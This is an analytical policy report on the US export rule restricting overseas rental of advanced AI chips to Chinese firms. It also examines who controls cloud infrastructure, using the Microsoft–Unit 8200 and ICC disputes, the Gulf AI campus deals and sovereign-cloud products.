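The administration acted before the Senate did. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS announced it on 16 November, it came into force on 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is unusual: a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

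The main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The group includes China, and the rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. BIS will review applications case by case.

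Suppose a server maker is about to send 1,000 B200s to a cloud company in Japan and knows that Alibaba will rent 500 of them. The server maker now needs a licence. If the cloud company instead signs Alibaba a year after delivery, whoever then makes the transfer needs the licence, even if they had nothing to do with the original sale. BIS says this could be the data centre's owner, its operator or another party.

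The rule's licence requirement still depends on chips that someone ships or transfers, and small rentals remain outside it. Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has considerably narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, therefore slightly overstates this when it says the rule treats remote access as an export. By contrast, the Remote Access Security Act would bring the service itself under the export rules.

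The rule also restricts an exemption for foreign manufacturers. American export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if its controlled American content is below a certain share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that sellers cannot use this exemption for covered chips they know are going to a prohibited use, even after a foreign company has built the chips into its own servers.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a growing cloud company that regularly needs new chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it expects to need. BIS can also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, which would affect their dealings with many more suppliers.

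"Commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show users of online shops and social media, are exempt. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could therefore keep renting chips for its video feed, but its provider would need a licence before ByteDance could train a large language model on the same scale.

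A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Shipments already on their way when the rule came out have until 21 December to arrive.

This requirement does not apply to chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as someone files monthly reports. Stan says the American companies file these reports, but Morrison Foerster says the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file them, which would usually be the seller.

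The exemption covers only the five-country requirement. Microsoft could receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, but its supplier would still need one if it knew that Microsoft would use the chips to serve ByteDance above the threshold. A Malaysian cloud company would need a licence even if it served only Malaysian hospitals. American companies therefore have an advantage at layer 6 in all five countries, and if their market share grows, the US government will be able to reach more computing through them.

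**Sites inside the United States.** The new rule seems not to cover American sites, although BIS refers to data centres "wherever located". An ordinary sale to a site in Texas is not an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Tan notes that BIS has no authority over such sales, even if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. On 4 December, after the rule had come into force, Nanos and colleagues wrote that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would cover these sites.

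### The threshold in chips

Computing power is "significant" under the rule when it exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP. The export regulations define a chip's TPP as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, which is why the formula has a factor of two. The B200 can perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. The Nvidia GB200 chips in the racks that Indosat bought are slightly faster.

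| Chip | Peak 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 333 |
| GB200 (each GPU) | 2,500 | 40,000 | 300 |

Both of the earlier rentals would be far above the threshold:

- INF Tech: 2,304 × 40,000 ≈ 92 million TPP, nearly 8 times the threshold
- Tencent: 15,000 × 36,000 = 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold

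The threshold is physically small. Three hundred GB200 chips fit into five racks and would cost about $19 million at $4.5 million a rack. At 34 per cent utilisation, they would take about 15 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's level for systemic risk. The threshold therefore covers much work unrelated to training leading models, such as running a popular chatbot.

The threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve, because it takes fewer chips of each new generation to reach it. BIS could raise the threshold, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on it.

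The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips across connected buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

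The rule is less clear on how to count several customers at one site. It refers to computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If five unrelated Chinese firms each rented 100 B200s from the same data centre, the total would be 18 million TPP, above the threshold, but each firm's share would be well below it. The cautious reading is to add the shares together. The threshold does not seem to apply to the total that one customer rents from unrelated providers, so a customer could stay below it at each one. Splitting rentals this way would be awkward for training a single large model but much less so for running finished models.

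### Who bears each duty

The table assigns the main duties to layers. Some duties fall on whichever company makes a transfer, so the third column gives the usual case.

| Duty | Layer | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence before supplying a data centre that serves Chinese firms above the threshold | 3 and 4 | Chip seller, server maker or reseller |
| Get a licence to send chips to the five countries | 3 and 4 | The same companies |
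| File reports on exempt shipments to American companies | 3 and 4 | The same companies |
| Check who the customers are and who owns them | 6, and 3 to a lesser extent | Cloud provider, with the seller asking questions |
| Get a licence if the use changes after delivery | 3, 5 or 6 | Owner of the chips, site operator or cloud provider |
| Get a licence within 90 days to continue existing service | 5 or 6 | Cloud provider, usually |
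| Make stricter checks on chip designers | Upstream of 3 | Chip factories and packaging companies |
| Prevent evasion | 1, through the host's own laws | Host government (no direct duty, but a risk of penalties) |

Layer 2 has no duties, since a builder has no role with the servers after handover. Most duties start at layer 3 but depend on information from layer 6. A server maker in Taiwan cannot know who will rent a chip in Osaka unless the cloud provider tells it. The provider has good reason to answer honestly, because it needs the chips and could lose access to future ones.

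The term "data center" is a weak point in the rule, as it was in Richardson and colleagues' count of operators. If a Japanese property company owns the building and Datasection owns the servers, the property company may not know that Tencent is the customer. Yet BIS's list of parties who might need a licence includes the "operator of the overseas data center". A cautious landlord will probably want a lease clause that makes the tenant responsible for customer checks, which would be sensible because the tenant has the customer records.

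The recommender exemption makes the provider's task harder, because the provider has to know what the customer is doing as well as who it is. A company that rents bare machines sees little of the customer's code and would have to rely on the customer's declarations, perhaps checked against power use and network traffic. Before the rule came out, Tan noted that a control based on the content of the work would leave providers to distinguish ordinary commercial use from high-risk training.

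### Consistency and leverage

The simplest argument for restricting rental is consistency. The US government restricts chip sales to China because it fears the military and intelligence uses of AI, and a rented chip can train the same model as a purchased one. Mike Lawler, who sponsors the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the new rule as an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands".

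The argument is strong for training but has limits. Some military systems, such as autonomous weapons, need local chips and cannot depend on a foreign data centre. Rented chips are also easier to take away than purchased ones. Renting is therefore less dangerous than buying, even if both produce the same model.

Tan doubts that individual customers rent enough chips to pose a large problem, noting that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. That is right about leading models, since OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025. But at 34 per cent utilisation, 2,300 chips could still perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, more than the EU's threshold. Tencent's cluster could perform about 9 × 10^25 in the same time, close to the reporting threshold in President Biden's order on AI. Tan's point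 about scale is therefore a weak reason to leave the largest rentals unrestricted.

Another argument for controlling rental is that it would make licences to buy chips more valuable to China, which would give Washington more bargaining power. Washington has traded these licences for Chinese concessions, including access to rare earth minerals. That works less well if Chinese companies can rent better chips than the ones Washington offers to sell. Tan reports that Beijing's response to American offers of the H200 has been lukewarm, and counts remote access as one of several reasons.

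Opponents reply that threatening to cut off rental is more useful than doing it. In Tan's words, the administration "can pull this lever only once". If it does so now for a small gain, it cannot use the threat later, when Chinese AI may be more dangerous. This argument is less persuasive against a rule with case-by-case licensing, because BIS can grant licences, refuse them or offer them in exchange for something. But Chinese companies will start to look for alternatives as soon as they think rental is unreliable, whatever BIS later decides.

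### What Washington can see

Some critics of cloud controls argue that renting chips to Chinese firms helps American intelligence. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, says that while Chinese laboratories work on rented machines abroad, the United States can monitor them and cut them off "almost instantly". Tan argues more cautiously that cloud providers could monitor their customers' work, although they generally say they do not, and that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information on foreigners from American providers.

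The two rentals in Indonesia and Japan do not fit this argument well. Neither Indosat nor Datasection is American, so the US government could not order them to hand over records or close an account unless they did enough business in the United States to fall under its jurisdiction. It could ask the host governments or threaten to withhold new chips, but both would take time. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because the US government can collect more intelligence inside the United States.

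The argument works much better for Chinese companies that rent from Amazon or Microsoft, or that use sites on American soil. The new rule seems to leave the American sites open, so it may push some Chinese customers towards the sites where Washington can see the most. BIS has not said this is its aim. Before the rule, Tan described the same shift as a weakness of restricting only foreign data centres, because Chinese firms could still use the chips.

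### Retaliation and Chinese chips

China can respond with controls of its own. In 2025 the United States extended its export rules to subsidiaries majority-owned by listed Chinese firms. Partly in response to this, and partly because of American tariffs, China's Ministry of Commerce imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths. The two governments suspended these measures for a year, but Tan notes that China still makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. Retaliation could therefore hurt industries unrelated to cloud computing.

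Patel and colleagues add that American technology companies all depend on Chinese suppliers, and that Nvidia and AMD employ engineers in China who make their chips easier to use. They also value the research Chinese laboratories publish openly, which American start-ups use. SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry to investors and suppliers, many of whom have an interest in open trade, but it does not oppose all controls. The same article says rules like Biden's Diffusion Rule "make the most sense".

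Restrictions might also push customers towards Chinese chips. Chinese developers could move their training home, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects some to do so while still running finished models abroad. Data centres in Southeast Asia could also install Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork. This is unlikely on a large scale for now because, as Tan points out, Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of chips to export.

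The longer term is harder to predict. Tan cites forecasts that Southeast Asia's colocation market will grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. If China could export plenty of chips by then, American suppliers might lose a large market because of American terms that look tolerable in 2026. The loss would be smaller because the rule favours American hyperscalers, which have little reason to install Chinese chips.

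### Costs for providers and host countries

The first commercial effects appeared within days. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reported on 26 November that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Nanos and colleagues, citing the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, say the instruction came from Nvidia. They add that data centres with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips and that banks had paused related loans. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

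These reports are early, and some of the business may resume once BIS starts to issue licences, so the halt could prove to be a delay, which would cost less than a cancellation. But it seems to go well beyond Chinese tenants, because the five-country requirement also covers local customers. It applies to a Thai university waiting for its first cluster as well as to a Malaysian provider that serves ByteDance.

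Host governments have reasons to object to cloud controls, which Tan expected to lose them revenue and relationships and to extend American authority over infrastructure on their soil. The new rule allows Commerce to impose import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower export control status on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia can still decide who builds a data centre in Johor, but it now risks American trade penalties if it does not monitor who uses the facility.

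BIS already has few staff for the chips it tracks, and the rule shifts much of the checking to companies. Tan warns that cloud providers would bear most of the expense of vetting customers. A small provider may turn away all Chinese customers, including those renting well below the threshold, because refusing them is cheaper than investigating who owns them.

### Shipment rules or service rules

Attaching the rule to layer 3 makes good sense when the provider is foreign. The United States has no direct authority over a Japanese company that rents computing in Osaka to a Chinese one, but the Japanese company needs American-designed chips. Even if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act and BIS regulated the service directly, withholding chips would probably still be the main way to enforce the rule against Datasection.

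American providers are different because the US government can regulate their services directly. A layer 6 rule would apply even to chips that Amazon installed years ago and to data centres in Virginia, and it would put the duty on the company with the customer records. Combining a condition on chip supply for foreign providers with a rule on the service for American providers and sites in the United States is therefore better supported than using either alone. The November rule includes the condition on chip supply but only some of the rule on the service.

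Whether to restrict rental at all depends on facts that are mostly not public. BIS did not quantify the computing involved when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). INF Tech's and Tencent's rentals together equal about 40,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so these two deals would add about 4 per cent. If all Chinese rentals abroad came to 10 per cent of what Chinese firms own, the rule would hardly be worth the trouble it causes. If they came to half, and included most of the training for China's best models, the case for the rule would be much stronger.

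The licence applications due by 17 February 2027 should give BIS its first systematic count, at least of the providers that apply. BIS could publish totals by country and by type of work without naming customers. Knowing what share of the rented chips belonged to American providers would help, because the argument about lost intelligence depends mostly on those providers.

If Chinese developers release weaker models, or release them later, while their American rivals keep improving, the restriction is probably working, although a chip shortage in China could have the same effect. If their demand moves to data centres in the United States, the gap in the rules for American sites will matter more than the one BIS has closed. If data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia start installing large numbers of Huawei chips, the critics will have been right about the long-term harm.

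## Who prevails when the holders of different layers disagree

The four views predict different winners when the holders of two layers disagree. Two disputes since 2025 are documented well enough to test those predictions. Both involved Microsoft and had a Dutch connection. One involved an Israeli military unit that kept data in a Dutch data centre, and the other involved the International Criminal Court (ICC), which has its seat in The Hague. The disputes were more about storage and email than about large clusters of AI chips, so they are better evidence on layer 6 than on layer 3.

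### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military spy agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. A later Guardian story, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, reported that the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and was stored in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

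Microsoft held layer 6 and presumably layers 3 to 5. The Netherlands had territorial jurisdiction over the building. The Israeli unit held no layer and had only a contract that forbade mass surveillance of civilians.

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had looked into the Israeli military's use of its technology by interviewing dozens of employees and reviewing documents, and had found no evidence of a breach. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry ran on other companies' clouds. On 15 August, it announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling.

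Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, writes in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the customer's files. They found evidence of the ministry's use of AI services and of how much Azure storage it consumed in the Netherlands, which supported parts of The Guardian's story. Smith acknowledges that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

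This fits Heim and colleagues' argument that a provider can check a claim against its usage records without reading the customer's data. The case is less encouraging about detection, because Microsoft presumably had much of the same billing data in May but could learn little from it until journalists told the company what to look for.

Microsoft announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, 50 days after the first story. By then the archive had apparently gone. Sources told The Guardian that the unit moved it out of the country in early August, within days of the story, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week takes a fast connection, though not an impossible one:

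8,000 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 106 gigabits per second

Israeli military officials, quoted in the press and then by Lawfare, said that the unit had backed up the data before the cut-off and that operations had not been harmed. They had reason to play down the loss, but the early transfer makes the claim believable. No Azure for Apartheid, a group that campaigns against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, welcomed the decision as "significant and unprecedented", according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but said Microsoft had not gone far enough because most of the contract was still intact.

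Microsoft therefore decided what its own cloud would host, and the customer seems to have kept the data and the ability to use it. An AI developer would find it harder to leave its cloud provider. Cruzes rates training as the least portable kind of AI work, because thousands of chips must stay synchronised. Batch analysis is rated the most portable, because it can wait, and an archive of phone calls is much closer to that. A developer that lost 50,000 chips halfway through a training run would need to find another 50,000 that were free and already wired together.

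Before signing a contract, customers can also limit a provider's power to refuse service. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* mentions contract protections that make it difficult for suppliers to cancel agreements with the Israeli government unilaterally. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises to improve its review of national-security work before it signs a contract, and to look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. Clearances matter because employees who hold them may know things about a customer that they cannot lawfully tell the company.

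The Dutch government could in principle have ordered Microsoft to preserve the archive, but it would have had to learn that the archive existed and get an order to the company within a few days, which is fast for a court.

### The International Criminal Court's email

In the ICC dispute, the pressure came from the provider's home government. The United States sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. It held none of the layers, but it had jurisdiction over Microsoft, the court's provider at layer 6. By mid-May Khan had lost his Microsoft email account.

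AP's *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025) reports that, according to ICC staff, Microsoft cancelled Khan's email address and he had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Both accounts could be true, since Khan lost his email while the court kept its service. Neither source establishes who switched off the account, or at whose insistence.

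In February 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs that the ICC had decided to end Khan's access, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When the MP Martin Wrigley said that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions, Milward answered "We did" and added that the ICC could switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in this evidence and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company repeated that it had never suspended services to the court.

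Milward's description of the software is right in general. In a business email service, the customer's administrators open and close individual accounts, while the provider's administrators can suspend the customer altogether. If the court's staff closed Khan's account, they may have feared what Microsoft would otherwise have to do. Whoever closed it, the American government got its result in about three months, perhaps without Microsoft having to touch the account.

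The International Criminal Court then began to replace its Microsoft software, choosing openDesk, an office suite from a company owned by the German state, in October 2025. The court's IT manager said it had to reduce its dependence "even if this is expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term" (Brussels Signal, 2025). A Microsoft spokesperson told TechRadar that nothing prevented the company from serving the court in future (*The International Criminal Court is ditching Microsoft software*).

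Later events undermined that assurance. On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. The measures cut it off from dollars, financial services and technology companies, and gave American businesses six months to end their ties, according to Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, calls this a six-month ultimatum to the court and its supporters. Azernews had earlier reported, in *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026), that Microsoft stopped working with the court in September. That report is weak evidence because it rests on one defence lawyer's remarks to the Russian news agency TASS.

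A Dutch company's reaction is more revealing than Microsoft's. In September 2026 ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions, according to the Russian trade publication CNews (2026). CNews also reported that month that the court was dropping every IT system from companies under American jurisdiction. If both reports are right, the court looked for a provider outside American jurisdiction, but fear of American sanctions could still drive such a provider away.

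The American threat worked even though the provider and the host country were both Dutch, because any company that loses access to dollars, banks or American suppliers may not survive. The view that the company running the site is in control does not explain this, because it traces a home government's power to the operator's nationality. European governments could offer legal protection or money, but so far they have been slow. Chris Elmore, answering for the British Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *International Criminal Court* (2026), said the government strongly disagreed with the sanctions and was still assessing what support might be appropriate.

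### Hosts that want a site and suppliers that don't

A host country has less to bargain with when it wants a data centre more than the foreign company does. Stanford HAI reports that American export controls on Nvidia chips long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Kazakhstan could provide land and electricity, but neither helped it get an American licence faster. In Britain, OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK project without the government's agreement, because as the planned tenant it could withdraw on its own.

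The British and Kazakh cases both support the views that chip suppliers and cloud providers prevail before a site opens, when those companies have the least to lose by refusing. Neither case proves that hosts are powerless, since Britain could still look for another tenant and Kazakhstan's problem was delay.

A host state's position improves once foreign property is on its soil. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare today's "sovereign AI" deals with the concessions that once gave American and British companies exclusive rights to land in the oil-producing Middle East. The companies had the contracts and the expertise, but the host states eventually nationalised the oil.

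Yew and colleagues point out that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came for something already in the ground, while AI companies bring the valuable part with them. A state that seizes a data centre therefore gets less lasting value than one that seizes an oil field. The chips fall behind every year, and the state would have trouble buying more.

### How the Gulf agreements divide control

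Companies and governments in the Gulf have tried to divide control before they build. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 and took a seat on its board. G42 agreed to run its applications on Azure, and the two companies gave the U.S. and UAE governments binding security assurances. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first large project, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The same month, Saudi Arabia set up its own AI company, Humain, under its sovereign wealth fund.

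The table shows the division of layers as the companies have described it. Entries marked "presumed" follow the usual business arrangements.

| Layer | Microsoft in the UAE | Stargate UAE | Humain in Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2. Land, power, construction | Khazna, G42's data-centre company, for the newest capacity | G42 | Humain |
| 3. Hardware | Microsoft | Nvidia supplies the chips; ownership unclear | Humain, buying from Nvidia and AMD |
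| 4. Integration | Microsoft (presumed) | Oracle and other American suppliers (presumed) | Humain with its suppliers (presumed) |
| 5. Operations | Khazna and Microsoft (presumed) | G42 for the building (presumed) | Humain (presumed) |
| 6. Cloud | Microsoft | Oracle, with OpenAI | Humain, with American partners |

Washington attached conditions at several layers. The UAE agreed to prevent the diversion of American technology, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Under the preliminary terms, about a fifth of the UAE's 500,000 chips a year would go to G42 and the rest to American companies working there. American companies would also run the data centres and manage the cloud services, so they would keep administrator access even where G42 owned the building.

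Microsoft has given the clearest figures on delivery. In November 2025 it said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under earlier licences, and had permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Measured by peak speed, the 21,500 equal about 6,800 H100s, which is small compared with the campus plans.

The licences that followed that month allow G42 and Humain up to 35,000 GB300s each, but do not show how many chips have arrived. At about 135 kilowatts per rack of 72, 35,000 GB300s would draw about 66 megawatts, or about a third of the first 200-megawatt stage of Stargate UAE, which was due in 2026. Announced capacity warrants some caution, because Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI has been distancing itself from several flagship projects, including ones in the United States and Norway.

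Building in stages gives the American side more leverage at first. When 200 megawatts are running and 800 are still to come, the UAE needs future licences for four-fifths of its chips, and a dispute would put them all at risk. That leverage shrinks as the site fills up. By the end, G42 would have a gigawatt of machines on its own site, and the US government could threaten to withhold only their replacements.

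G42 is also preparing for a time when it might need American companies less. Its subsidiary Core42 markets itself as the Gulf's sovereign alternative to the American hyperscalers, according to Stanford HAI. If Core42's engineers learn to run large clusters, G42 could keep more of a site working after an American withdrawal. For now, each side holds parts that are of little use without the other's, so both have reason to avoid a break. The agreements do not obviously cover what would happen if a break occurred.

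### What sovereign-cloud products change

Other governments buy "sovereign" cloud services for protection. Stanford HAI surveyed those sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon and sorted them by who operates the cloud. Amazon's European service is listed separately below because it has local staff but no local owner.

| Arrangement | Example | What it changes | What still depends on the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
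| Customer holds the encryption keys | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | The customer can withdraw the keys and leave Microsoft with unreadable data | Ownership, operation and continued service |
| Local staff, foreign owner | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | EU residents run a system separate from Amazon's global network | Ownership, through Amazon's German subsidiaries |
| Local partner operates | S3NS (on Google's cloud) and Bleu (on Microsoft's), both in France | French companies hold administrator access, which makes foreign data requests harder to enforce | The underlying technology and its updates |
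| Disconnected cloud | Google Distributed Cloud | The service can keep running if the vendor's network is cut off | Repairs, later versions and new hardware |

The two Microsoft disputes help show what these products would achieve. Customer-held encryption keys protect secrecy, but the Israeli Unit 8200's problem was continuity of service. If the unit had held its own keys, Microsoft could still have disabled its storage, since closing an account does not require reading its data. The keys would not have hindered the review either, because the reviewers worked from Microsoft's business records.

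A local partner would have helped the ICC more. If a company like Bleu had run the court's email, Microsoft could not have closed Khan's account directly, even under an American order. Microsoft might still have had to stop supplying the partner, and the partner's directors would have faced the same choice as ProcoliX's, with more American business to lose.

Stanford HAI judges that Amazon's version gives narrower legal protection because Amazon owns the subsidiaries that run it. European staff could refuse an instruction from Amazon, and European law might protect them. But Amazon could replace the managers, a power it would not have over Thales, the French defence company that owns most of S3NS.

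Disconnected systems offer the most independence and seem to suit military and intelligence customers best. But Stanford HAI doubts how isolated some of them are, and notes warnings that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to an American cut-off. Milward told MPs that Microsoft's Azure Local could run disconnected "over a period of time" for certain kinds of work. Before relying on the service, a customer would want to know how long that period is.

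Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of European privacy law. Stanford HAI reads these promises as an implicit admission that American jurisdiction still applies, which seems right. A lawsuit could give a customer some months to move, if the court suspended the order in the meantime. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to Stanford HAI, and one of the survey's four writers consults for Google, but the survey's conclusions are not flattering to these companies.

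More basically, Yew and colleagues worry that companies that sell sovereignty get to define it. Vendors will naturally define it as whatever they can supply, such as keeping data in the country. A government that accepts this definition may stop asking who could turn the service off.

### Whether day-to-day control matters more than ownership

Cruzes argues that law and ownership matter less in practice than operational sovereignty, which he describes as a loop in which the holder observes the state of the system, decides what to do, checks the decision and carries it out within its own policies and physical limits. He proposes that automated tools do much of this, with sensors throughout the site and a simulation that tests each change before it takes effect.

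On this account, France gains more from S3NS's administrators than it would from owning the building they work in. The argument is persuasive for day-to-day operations, when administrators decide which jobs run and which users get access.

The Microsoft cases complicate this account. Microsoft had operational control of the Israeli unit's storage and used it effectively once it decided to act. But control begins with observation, and Microsoft had chosen, for good privacy reasons, not to look at what the unit stored. It could see the volumes and locations of the data but learned what they meant from a newspaper.

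If Milward is right, the ICC had day-to-day control over its own user accounts, yet its chief prosecutor still lost his. ProcoliX presumably had full control of its machines when it gave up the contracts. In these cases the operator carried out a decision that someone else had shaped with a credible threat. So although operational control is good evidence of who can act quickly, it is poor evidence of whose wishes the action will serve.

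Cruzes writes mainly about engineering limits such as electricity, cooling water and network capacity. His argument is stronger for these limits, which involve no adversary who could threaten the operator. An owner who cannot see that a cooling system is failing will lose the use of the machines, even with clear legal title to them.

### What a fair test of each view would look like

Public disputes are a biased sample. A conflict reaches the newspapers when somebody resists or leaks, so a government whose threats always work will rarely appear in the sample. Customers whom providers quietly turned away will also be missing. A fair test would need records of orders and refusals that never became public, perhaps collected through confidential reporting like that already done by banks.

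It would also have to define winning in advance. Microsoft won if its aim was to get the archive off its servers, but probably lost if its aim was to stop the surveillance. Whether the event supports the cloud-provider view therefore depends on the definition.

A good test of the view that the host country prevails would be a case in which the host orders a foreign-run site to keep serving a customer whom the operator's home government wants cut off. Shutting a site down is too easy a test, because it only requires cutting the power. If the service continued for a year under the host's protection, with working software and spare parts, that would be much better evidence for the view.

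Testing the view that the site's operator is in control requires cases in which layers 5 and 6 belong to companies of different nationalities. Stargate UAE would qualify if G42 runs the building while Oracle runs the cloud. The cloud provider would be in control if an American order took effect there within hours despite G42's objections, but the site's operator would be if G42 could keep the service running without Oracle.

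The test for chip suppliers would have to run much longer. Researchers would compare a site that lost its supply with similar sites that kept theirs, and measure how much computing each could do after two years. They would have to include smuggled, rented and Chinese chips. If the customer had replaced most of the missing capacity, that would be evidence against the view, even if the supplier had never sold it another chip.

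A test of the cloud-provider view should measure how many days pass after a customer's account closes before the same work resumes elsewhere, and on how many chips. The gap may have been close to zero for Unit 8200's archive. It might be months for a developer in the middle of a large training run, but no public case has yet established that figure.

The ICC will soon provide a partial test, because American companies have until about 9 April 2027 to end their ties with it. If the court is still holding hearings and exchanging documents on European systems that summer, it will have shown that a determined customer with a sympathetic host can survive losing its American providers, at least for office software. If more European companies follow ProcoliX, replacing the American vendor will have been the easier part of the switch.
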